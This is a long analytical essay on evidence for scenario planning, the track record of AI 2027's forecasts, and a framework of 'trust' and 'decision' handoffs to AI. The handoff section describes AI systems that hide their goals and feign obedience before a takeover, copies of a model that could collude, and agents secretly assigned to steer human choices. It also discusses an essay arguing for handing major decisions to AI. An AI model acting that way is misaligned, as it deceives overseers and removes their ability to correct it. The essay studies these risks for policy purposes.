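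Students in a strategy exercise may not behave like officials who know their subject. Phadnis and colleagues therefore ran workshops at three American transport organisations: a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Planners, company executives and other invited experts assessed real proposals for roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Before the workshop, each expert answered a questionnaire, then read about one scenario. In the morning, experts with the same scenario watched a video about it, discussed what it would mean for the region, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. After lunch, everyone met to compare results across the scenarios. The experts answered the questionnaire again after each session.

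At the port, 71 per cent of judgements changed after the morning session, usually in the direction of the scenario. When an investment suited the scenario an expert had worked on, 63 per cent of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of changed judgements overall. When the investment was wasteful in that scenario, 69 per cent became less favourable. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37 per cent of their judgements.

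This result is partly a product of the study's design, because the same people voted on which investments were useful and then answered the questionnaire. Still, it suggests that briefing ministers with a single scenario could bias them towards what that scenario requires. The experts had spent only one morning on a randomly assigned future and had no reason to think it more likely than the others, yet afterwards they were more inclined to build what it required.

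Seeing all the scenarios barely changed the experts' average confidence at the port, which was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent afterwards, although about 70 per cent of individual judgements had changed. Some experts became surer and others less sure, so scenarios may reduce overconfidence less generally than Schoemaker's result suggested.

The clearest benefit appeared at the federal agency, where 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside and deciding later, the most flexible. Experts chose the least flexible option 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards, while support for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

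Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, so they could not show that the scenarios caused the shift. A day of discussing infrastructure with other experts might have caused it instead, and people often change some answers when they fill in a questionnaire twice. The statistical test also treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent, so the result is less certain than it appears. It is still worth considering because the participants were working experts who knew that a real agency would consider their advice.

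Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, compared two groups who used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. One group's tool presented the future as scenarios and the other's as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, meaning those that performed well across the whole range of possibilities. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* attributes most of the difference to the attention the scenario group paid to the worst cases.

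Scenarios may also help people abandon a strategy that has stopped working. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) reports on a laboratory business game designed so that players had to change strategy to succeed. Those who analysed several scenarios were more likely to switch, apparently because the exercise helped them believe in a new strategy. The effect depended on their earlier performance.

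### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how each researcher defined success. Tetlock looked for accurate probabilities and found that scenarios made them worse, while Gong and colleagues looked for robust choices and found that scenarios led to more of them. The same habit could explain both results, since a person who dwells on a vivid disaster will overestimate its probability and also prepare for it.

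Whether that preparation is wise still depends on the probability. Suppose one policy is worth £100 million in most futures but nothing in one bad future, while a more robust policy is worth £70 million in all of them. The first policy is better on average if the chance of the bad future is below 30 per cent. If everyone agrees that the chance is 5 per cent, choosing the robust policy wastes money. If informed people put it anywhere between 5 and 60 per cent, as they might for some AI risks, the robust policy is much easier to defend.

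Schoemaker thought scenarios work by using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. A manager who has ignored a possible future starts to take it seriously because a good story makes it feel likely. This could explain why Tetlock's foxes did badly. They were already considering alternatives, so they had less overconfidence to correct and the stories pushed them too far. If so, a scenario exercise should be more useful to a ministry that has planned for only one future than to a team of experienced forecasters.

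The number of scenarios also matters, because reading a second one can change how people judge the first. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their forecasts for one scenario changed when they had also seen its opposite, even though the second scenario contained no information about the first. An official might similarly judge the job losses in the UK's Open Frontier scenario to be mild only because the same report includes Take-Off.

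Scenarios can make routine decisions worse. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* compared people who forecast demand from past sales alone with people who also received scenarios for the coming period. The scenarios could harm both the forecasts and the decisions about how much to produce. Past sales are a good guide to next month's sales, and a scenario can distract people from them. There is no equivalent record for the effects of AI systems that do not exist yet, so this finding probably applies more to setting next year's software budget than to planning for superintelligence.

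The experiments also differed in what people did with the scenarios. The forecasters in Istanbul read a single sentence, whereas the transport experts spent a day arguing, voting and explaining their votes to colleagues. Wack's experience at Shell suggests that only the second kind of exercise changes how managers think. The experiments fit that view but do not establish it, because none randomly assigned some people to read a set of scenarios and others to work through the same set. The question matters for AI scenarios because far more officials will read a report than attend a workshop.

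### Judgement and real policy

Of these studies, only the forecasting tournament and Tetlock's earlier work on predictions checked people's answers against real events, and neither tracked how a policy turned out. The fishery and the business game were simulations. The transport proposals were real, but they had a 30-year horizon, so Phadnis and colleagues could hardly measure the results of the roads and ports. They measured what experts recommended instead.

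The wider literature is large but does little to fill the gap. In 2023, Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette published a review of existing reviews in the journal *Futures*, covering the types of scenario planning and their effectiveness. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature asserts that the method works but rarely offers robust evidence of how its recommended features produce results. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* argues that researchers mostly publish success stories and would learn more by documenting failures.

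A technical report by the European Environment Agency examined 52 studies that evaluated scenario planning and also found too little research on its influence to offer policymakers much guidance. It did identify some reasons why even well-made scenarios fail to affect policy, such as irrelevant information, a lack of support from the people concerned, and weak links to the organisation meant to use them. These have little to do with how well the scenarios describe the future.

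Companies that use scenarios seem to perform better. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but they note that its design cannot rule out that stronger firms are more likely to use scenarios in the first place. When governments require companies to use scenarios, many do the minimum. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, describe a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most gave few details of how they had built the scenarios or used them in their strategy, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. If every government department had to test its policies against AI scenarios, many could also do the minimum.

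Scenarios may also influence an organisation more slowly, even after its leaders reject them. Chermack and colleagues recount how planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote three scenarios after a new director asked for a 20-year strategy in 2005. The planners took commercial spaceflight seriously, but many of the centre's leaders thought it unrealistic for companies to carry people into space. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre in its traditional role. But the discussions introduced the idea of the centre as an "integrator" that would link NASA with companies and foreign partners, and the centre later formed such alliances and appointed a chief technologist.

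The leaders were wrong about commercial spaceflight, since companies now carry astronauts into orbit. But the story comes from a researcher with more than three decades at NASA. The centre might also have turned to industry anyway once companies had working rockets, and no comparable centre went without scenarios, so nobody can tell how much difference the scenarios made.

A government could make that comparison with 40 policies that are due for review. It could randomly choose 20 to stress-test against AI scenarios, and give the teams responsible for the other 20 the same amount of time for an ordinary review. Outside experts who did not know which policies had been stress-tested could then judge all 40. Two years later, the government could check how many policies in each group ministers had to rewrite because of AI.

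## How have AI scenarios fared, and should they carry probabilities?

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because its authors attached dates and numbers to many events. Until the summer of 2026, AI mostly improved more slowly than in the story. In November the authors concluded that AI was speeding up its own development sooner than they had predicted, and they went back to expecting superhuman AI researchers in 2027. The British scenarios are harder to check because they carry no probabilities. People who write and use scenarios disagree about whether to include probabilities.

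### Slower than the story

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario. A measure that took 18 months to rise as far as it rises in 12 months of the story, for instance, would have a pace of 67 per cent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65 per cent and most of the non-numerical predictions on schedule. Because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, the group averaged within each category first. Counting all 15 equally would have given 75 per cent.

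In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. But it also dropped some older predictions, including one about a coding test on which AI had fallen well short, so the higher figure does not by itself show that AI was catching up with the scenario.

| In the story | In reality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves 85 per cent of a standard set of coding problems by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5 per cent, and 81 per cent at the end of the year | Late |
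| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly early |
| Leading AI companies are worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October 2025 | Late |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The top American companies were within about 2 months of each other | Wrong |
| Chinese models are about 6 months behind the best American ones in mid-2026 | They were about 4 months behind on one index, which may understate the gap | About right |
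| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | There was no sign of this by August | Not yet |
| The leading company is secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was | Not yet |

The forecasters' biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. The survey they chose to measure this showed no progress. They now wonder whether they picked the wrong survey, because AI seems to them far more prominent than it was a year ago. They may be right, but forecasters are hard to hold to account if they can replace a measure after a miss.

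They also did badly on how much AI was speeding up AI research, which moved at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace in the first grading. One of the group explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so the scenario's starting point had been too high.

The authors graded their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet that lets others check the grades. A bigger limitation is that events have so far tested only the part of the story that extends existing trends. The AI that hides its goals, the decision about whether to keep using it and the two endings all come in 2027 or later, so good grades for 2025 and 2026 are only weak evidence about them.

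### The most likely year and the median

At the launch, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Scott Alexander's blog, called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that roughly four out of five possible futures would be slower. Shortly afterwards, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quoted Kokotajlo as predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", which many readers would take as a deadline. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario clarifying that 2027 had been only their most likely single year, or mode, and not their median, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the event will have happened.

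These can differ because the forecast is skewed. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it could take decades. Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster gave these invented probabilities for the year AGI would arrive:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in that year | 10% | 25% | 18% | 12% | 10% | 25% |
| Chance by the end of that year | 10% | 35% | 53% | 65% | 75% | |

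The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2028, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent. This forecaster could honestly set a story in 2027 while believing there was a 65 per cent chance that AGI would arrive later.

Real forecasts can be far more lopsided. In August 2026 Lifland estimated when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone the group calls the "automated coder". He gave a 10 per cent chance that this would happen by June 2027, 50 per cent by January 2030 and 90 per cent by October 2070.

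Writing the story one step at a time may also have made it fast, because a writer who always picks the most likely next step will tend to finish too early. Suppose a story has three stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of taking 6 months, a 30 per cent chance of taking 12 and a 20 per cent chance of taking 24. Picking the most likely length for each stage gives a total of 18 months. But if the stages are independent, there is only a 12.5 per cent chance that all three take 6 months, the most likely total is 24 months, and the median is 36.

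### The timeline model and its critics

The dates are based on a mathematical model, which at first relied on METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. The main objection to the model concerns how it expects that length to grow. If the length doubles every six months, growth is exponential. But the authors thought each doubling might come faster than the one before, which would make growth "superexponential", and people disagree strongly about how much to expect this.

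The choice of growth curve can matter more than the data. Suppose that AI can now do one-hour tasks, and that automating a coder's job requires tasks of 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work. That takes just over 14 doublings. If each doubling takes six months, AI gets there in about seven years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, it gets there in just under four. On the second curve, AI could do infinitely long tasks within five years, whatever task length it started from, because the ever-shorter doublings add up to 60 months.

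FutureSearch, a contributor to AI 2027, had doubts from the start. Its *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) gave superhuman coders a smaller chance of arriving soon than AI 2027 did. The AI 2027 team also mistakenly shared a graph showing the wrong curve. By February 2026, AI was keeping pace with the curve they had meant to show, but progressing at only 66 per cent of the pace of the one they had shared.

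*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* largely accepts the objection and admits that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder. The model had predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but Lifland had set his own median at 2030 to allow for errors he could not identify.

They responded by adding two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. The simplest version of the coding method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If programmers are only 1.2 times as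 fast today, the date is a year later. That is a large difference, but much smaller than the differences people can get by changing the shape of the older curve.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because he had supplied the estimates for all three.

### Back to 2027

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that the authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027.

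Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance.

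All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that they have moved too far. METR's finding concerns research on AI, so it cannot show that AI will soon master fields where data are harder to collect. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli also finds some of the reported gains hard to believe, calculating that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to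 losing its best models.

When OpenAI asked its researchers, they typically said they would give up only 40 per cent of their colleagues to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli says this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That probably understates AI's total effect, because the researchers were comparing the latest model with an older one, not with having no AI. But the first objection applies regardless. AI could take over AI research and still be slow to match experts in medicine or diplomacy.

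Other observers fall in between. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and warns against plans that work only if AI arrives then, or only if it does not. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20 per cent, which is still high enough that a government would want a plan.

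### The British scenarios of 2023

A set of explorative scenarios should cover the questions and outcomes that turn out to matter. The Government Office for Science reviewed its 2023 questions for the new edition and decided they still captured the main uncertainties. This is a respectable result for a period of such rapid change. Between mid-2024 and late 2025 alone, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million to 800 million.

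The range of answers held up less well, because AI agents had already passed the low end for capability by 2026. An official who had treated that low end as the slowest plausible case for 2030 would have had to start again four years before that date.

The 2023 team was partly right and partly lucky on geopolitics. Its "AI 'Wild West'" scenario would have somewhat prepared readers for China taking the lead in models that anyone can download. The team included no scenario with strong global cooperation, but this has done little harm so far because the world has moved towards rivalry.

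But nobody can tell whether these developments surprised the office, because it never said how likely it thought they were.

### Should a scenario carry a probability?

The office has again left out likelihoods, arguing that calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Percentages would also be hard to assign, because they should add up to 100 only if exactly one scenario will happen, and the office expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. If 2030 combines the weak adoption of Slow Burn with the cybercrime of Open Frontier, it is unclear which scenario has come true.

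*AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy instead. It argued that concrete predictions, together with public disagreement, would let people find out years later who had been right. Its authors' gradings support this, since the British report was not specific enough for anyone to compile such a detailed list of its errors. But a date with no probability beside it is easy to misread. Readers might have been much less confused about 2027 if the first page had given the authors' probability of AGI by the end of that year.

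*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), takes a position between the two. It advises officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as exact figures to optimise around. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. In the same way, governments should look for plausible AI futures that would have serious consequences and for which preparation is inadequate. The review also recommends agreeing in advance which developments would prompt a rethink.

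It adds that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would change the outcome. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that criminals will use AI to shut down several hospitals by 2030. A minister cannot decide from that number alone whether to fund better defences. The defences may be well worth buying if they would cut the chance to 10 per cent, but if they would cut it only to 19, the money should probably go elsewhere. So the review calls for forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the risk changes under different policies.

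This is good advice on which futures to prepare for, but a ministry needs at least rough odds to decide how much to spend on each. A sensible compromise is to give probabilities for milestones and for the effects of policies, but not for whole scenarios. The office could publish a range of expert estimates of the probability that AI will outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030. Officials could then use Take-Off to think through the consequences without guessing how seriously its authors took it.

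### How reliable are the numbers?

Sarma and colleagues give several reasons for caution. AGI has not arrived, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. In an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters who do well on questions that close within months may do badly on vaguer ones that stay open for decades. Small teams build the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce their results.

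The tests that forecasters rely on also become less useful as models improve. On one exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023, close to human experts. Later models had such similar scores near the top that the exam could no longer distinguish between them.

The date a forecast gives can depend as much on how terms are defined as on the evidence. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The careful review by Sarma and colleagues describes Kokotajlo's change of view in 2025 as a move from about 2027 to about 2030, but this appears to compare his most likely year with a later median.

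Sarma and colleagues trust trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, more than any particular date. They consider the difference between 2027 and 2030 to be of "limited operational consequence". That may be true for a defence strategy, but those three years could determine whether a department that needs three years to recruit and train AI safety testers has them ready in time.

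A good forecast of what AI can do could still mislead an official about how it will affect jobs or public services. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow.

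The record of *AI 2027* gives them some support. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users in 2025, even as coding agents took off. But revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario while capability mostly lagged behind it, so some customers have been quick to pay for what AI can already do. A labour ministry therefore needs separate forecasts of when AI will be able to do a job and when employers will use it for that job.

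### Forecasts that change the future

A forecast can also alter the events it describes. Sarma and colleagues point out that predictions of early AGI can attract money and talent that bring it closer, or make regulation seem more urgent. This is not always a problem. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that computer chips were improving at a steady rate, and the industry adopted that rate as its timetable. Companies kept to it partly because they expected their competitors to do so.

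*AI 2027* is a useful test because it reached people who could act on it. Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to the Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management, according to the AI Futures Project. A story about a disastrous race could have persuaded Washington either to slow AI down or to race harder.

There is little evidence that it did either. In July 2025, three months after the scenario came out, the White House published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*. But the US government had been shifting its focus from safety to growth since January, so the scenario is unlikely to have caused that shift. By August 2026, China had not consolidated its AI projects, although the authors had predicted it would, and the survey they had chosen showed no rise in public attention. Support for slowing down did grow inside AI companies, but their staff may have been responding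 to the acceleration they could see for themselves. The hearing shows that senators were willing to listen, but not that the scenario changed government policy.

The effect could still come later, and the authors' forecasts now allow for it. Since August 2026 they have based their dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If alarmed governments slow AI down, as the authors want, the forecasts will not be wrong, but nobody will be able to show that they were right.

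## What counts as a handoff to AI?

Forecasts of automated coders and superhuman researchers describe what AI will be able to do, but its effects will also depend on how much people let it do and whether they could stop it if they changed their minds. A handoff occurs when a person, organisation or state trusts AI systems, lets them make decisions, or both. Daniel Kokotajlo described the idea in a rough draft, *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026), and asked for comments because the AI Futures Project might use it in its next scenario report. The group expects handoff to become a heated political issue and wants decisionmakers to track whether and when they are handing off to AI.

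### Trust and decisions

In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do serious harm and rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, people let AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human still formally approves them. Either kind of handoff can be small or large.

Kokotajlo gives small examples from programming. A programmer has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write most of a program. Tests suggest that the agent could slip in security flaws unnoticed, but it probably wouldn't, so the programmer makes a trust handoff by using the code. The programmer also makes a decision handoff if they stop choosing how to organise the files and accept whatever the agent suggests unless it is obviously absurd.

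The large examples come from *AI 2027*. By September 2027, OpenBrain has handed off trust to Agent-4, which is helping to secure the company's own network while it designs its successor. If Agent-4 only seems loyal, it and its successor could end up controlling the world. By July 2028, in the slowdown ending, the American superintelligence still answers to its oversight committee but negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart on its own. The committee does not object, because whenever members objected in the past, the system patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. They could still say no, but in practice they have handed off decisions.

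Kokotajlo compares handing decisions to AI with a child king leaving his kingdom to a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind. This suggests a rough test for whether a government has handed off its decisions: could an outsider predict them from its AI's goals? The test could mislead if the AI had learned to recommend whatever the minister already wanted, because its recommendations would then predict the minister's choices just as well.

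### One without the other

Suppose a bank uses AI to maintain its payment software. Managers decide on every new feature, but nobody at the bank could find a flaw the AI had hidden. The bank has handed off trust but not decisions. Now suppose a council lets an AI choose which potholes to fill each week, and an official signs the list without reading it. The council has handed off those decisions but very little trust, because the worst the AI could do is leave some holes unfilled.

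On a large scale, trust handoff is likely to come before decision handoff. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems are on course to take over from about September 2027, but they pretend to be obedient. For at least several months, executives and politicians still debate what to do and give orders, and the systems carry them out. The reverse order is hard to imagine, because AI systems would have to make all the important decisions while human and AI guards watched them well enough to prevent any takeover attempt from succeeding. Kokotajlo therefore sees decision handoff as the more intense form, which comes after trust handoff and possibly much later.

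Handing off trust and handing off decisions also require different evidence. Kokotajlo imagines the board of a fast-growing nonprofit choosing a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board, get rivals removed from it and become impossible to fire. Another would be honest and follow every order, but might have different values or a greater appetite for risk, and take the organisation in a direction the board never wanted. A government needs good reason to think that its AI systems will not deceive it or seize power before it hands off trust, and it also needs to know that they share its aims before it hands off decisions. One reply to the draft adds that the systems must be competent, which means being wise and really trying, even on questions where nobody can easily check the answer, such as what an AI company's safety strategy should be.

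Leaders might hand off trust to AI on a large scale because the alternatives look worse. In an arms race on the brink of war, they might think that AI would handle the crisis better than they could, and they could not let it make the decisions without trusting it. Kokotajlo also suggests that rival powers that cannot trust each other's promises might rely on AI systems trained to enforce an agreement.

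### Too early and too late

The AI Futures Project expects most powerful actors to hand off trust to AI too early and decisions too late. It thinks companies and politicians may well let AI automate AI research, or bring it into the armed forces, while the evidence still doesn't rule out that the AI is hiding its goals. Yet they may keep a "human in the loop" long after the human has become mostly a hindrance. A company might let its AI systems run their own data centres and improve themselves, while a health ministry takes a year to consider each treatment those systems design. The world would then face the risk of an AI takeover without getting much of the benefit of AI.

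The group is not confident about this, and its comparison with a chief executive suggests why such a period might be sensible. A government can trust its AI not to seize power and still doubt that it has the right aims. But that reasoning holds only if the trust is justified. Once AI systems are able to take over, a minister's right to reject their plans protects people from an honest system with different aims, but not from a dishonest one.

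Companies may never make either choice deliberately. A supplement to *AI 2040*, summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, plans for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. It predicts that companies in general will act less sensibly, making AI more capable too quickly, trying to stay in the loop, and then handing off by default as people become too slow to follow events. The supplement, which its writers call a very rough draft, recommends deciding in advance what level of capability would justify a handoff, watching for it, and then handing off on purpose if that still looks better than the alternatives.

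### Objections to the terms

One reader of the draft saw little use for the distinction between handing off trust and handing off decisions until reaching the claim about bad timing. Kokotajlo replied that the distinction also prevents a common confusion. If a critic attacks a plan to hand off to AI as soon as possible, its supporters can answer that humans will still make all the important decisions. Both may be right, because the critic is talking about trust and the supporters are talking about decisions.

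Another reader complained that the terms have no clear threshold. Kokotajlo's draft suggests that people might never hand off trust if AI systems from different companies watched one another. Elsewhere it counts much the same arrangement as a trust handoff, because the systems could still collude. Without a clear threshold, nobody could show that a prediction of a trust handoff by a given date was wrong. People could also disagree about whether a trust handoff is inevitable only because they define it differently. Someone might defend the modest claim that AI systems running the economy could take over if they all acted together, then treat it as proof that a reckless handoff was coming.

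The same reader pointed out that employees already hold comparable power over owners. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers as a whole could seize shareholders' property. Yet nobody describes shareholders as having handed off trust to the working class. Kokotajlo liked the comparison and admitted that it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms.

The comparison with employees is inexact, because thousands of employees have different interests and would struggle to plot in secret, whereas thousands of copies of one model may share the same goals. The danger therefore depends on how independent the systems are of one another and on what they could do together.

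The reader proposed describing oversight instead: how much of it there is, how carefully people have designed the checks, and whether power rests with one AI or with several competing ones. An inspector could determine these things more easily than whether an AI system could take over. But ten inspectors might be able to control one model and not its successor, so a description of oversight also has to cover what the AI can do. Kokotajlo replied that a company that makes no effort to control its AI has not handed off trust if the AI is too weak to do serious harm.

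Neither term specifies who is accountable. The official who signs the pothole list without reading it is presumably still responsible for it, even though the AI chose every pothole.

### When a leader relies on AI briefings

A president could make every decision personally and still depend on AI for the information behind it. A reader of Kokotajlo's draft suggested calling this "epistemic handoff", and thought it began to look like decision handoff in disguise. An adviser can settle much of a decision in advance by choosing which facts reach the president, which options go on the list and how risky each one sounds. *AI 2040* warns of an extreme case, in which a tiny group controls the world's only superintelligences for some months. The group chooses from a list of options that the superintelligences wrote, and some of those options amount to taking over the world.

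Some evidence suggests that advice of this kind is powerful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which each AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option. The human participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests.

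Relying on a better-informed adviser is often rational. Lange (2025) asks when people should defer to AI recommendations that are more accurate than those of human experts, as they already are for some medical diagnoses. Doctors can check thousands of diagnoses against what later happened to the patients, but a president has no such record for briefings on whether a rival is about to attack. A president who also gets briefings from human analysts, or from another company's AI, has a better chance of noticing a slant in the AI's briefings and has handed off less.

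### Scale and reversibility

Later online discussion suggested also describing a handoff's scale and reversibility. A single programmer, a company, a government, a group of governments or humanity as a whole can hand off to AI. Far fewer people may make the decision than bear the risk. For example, if one company puts AI in charge of designing more powerful AI, everybody else is exposed to the result.

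Reversibility is how easily people could take back what they have handed over. The programmer can go back to writing code by hand. A government may keep the legal right to overrule its AI but lose the ability, because officials who spend ten years only reviewing proposals may forget how to write their own. Their reviews could still sound competent long after they have lost that skill. The child king can dismiss his vizier whenever he likes, but if he never learned to read the accounts, he will soon have to appoint someone else to do it.

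After a large trust handoff, people may also need the AI's cooperation to reverse it. A well-intentioned system might offer to return power once it had dealt with the emergency that prompted the handoff, or if it concluded that the handoff had been a mistake. This would work only if human institutions were still able to take over, with staff who had kept in practice. People would have to keep paying for those institutions even while the AI was performing well, when the expense would look most wasteful.

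### Should people hand off the largest decisions?

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The essay argues that AI could be more intelligent than people, fast enough to keep up with rapid change, and more virtuous, because developers can build it with moral aims. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay as a personal guest post.

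Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems that weigh moral arguments and change their values in response, instead of preserving today's values. Nearly all past societies did things that now seem appalling, so ours is probably making serious moral errors too. The essay's examples are neglecting the suffering of wild animals and, in future, of conscious digital minds. AI advisers might point out such errors, but people would often ignore the advice, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it.

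The essay says a handoff should require strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming. The systems should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have made good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current systems are not coherent enough. The essay says humans should first spend a period making decisions in consultation with AI, and an early handoff should include a legal way to reverse it, similar to a constitutional convention. It adds that people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

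Bentham's Bulldog argues against permanently keeping a human in the loop by saying that giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve his chess. But Carlsen and the amateur both want to win, whereas people disagree about what governments should try to achieve. A veto protects people whose aims differ from the decision-maker's. The essay's case depends partly on AI doing things that most people oppose, since people are least likely to correct an error themselves when they oppose the correction. Readers who believe in moral truths that AI can discover might accept this, but others would be giving up their power to object for the sake of values they may never share.

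It is also unclear whether anyone could tell that the conditions had been met. A reader commenting on Forethought's site would not accept a handoff until AI had shown virtue in the face of real pain and possible extinction. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) notes that even a proposal in favour of full autonomy listed among its risks a system that meets its performance goals while making incorrect decisions. An AI's good record of running companies might therefore be weak evidence of how it would govern.

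Handing power to the wrong AI could do permanent harm. According to *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, most possible minds would not value a diverse future, and a superintelligence of that sort would probably take the resources that other civilisations need. Bentham's Bulldog would not hand power to such a system either. The two disagree largely over how reliably people could recognise one.

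Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control is risky too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and that humans can always hand over power later. That last point seems to favour waiting, because people who have given up control may depend on the AI to give it back. But waiting is harmful if decisions soon come too fast for humans to make well.

Some people would object to a handoff on grounds of dignity, even if AI always decided correctly. They think humans owe it to one another to make life-altering decisions themselves, such as whether to take a child away from its parents.

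Economic pressure may make human control hard to keep. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) warned that once AI outperforms people at nearly all jobs, there will be strong incentives to let it run companies and other institutions, even if developers have solved alignment. AI-run companies could also operate much faster. A company that insisted on human decisions might then lose to one that let AI decide, so keeping humans in charge would probably require rules that bind all companies.

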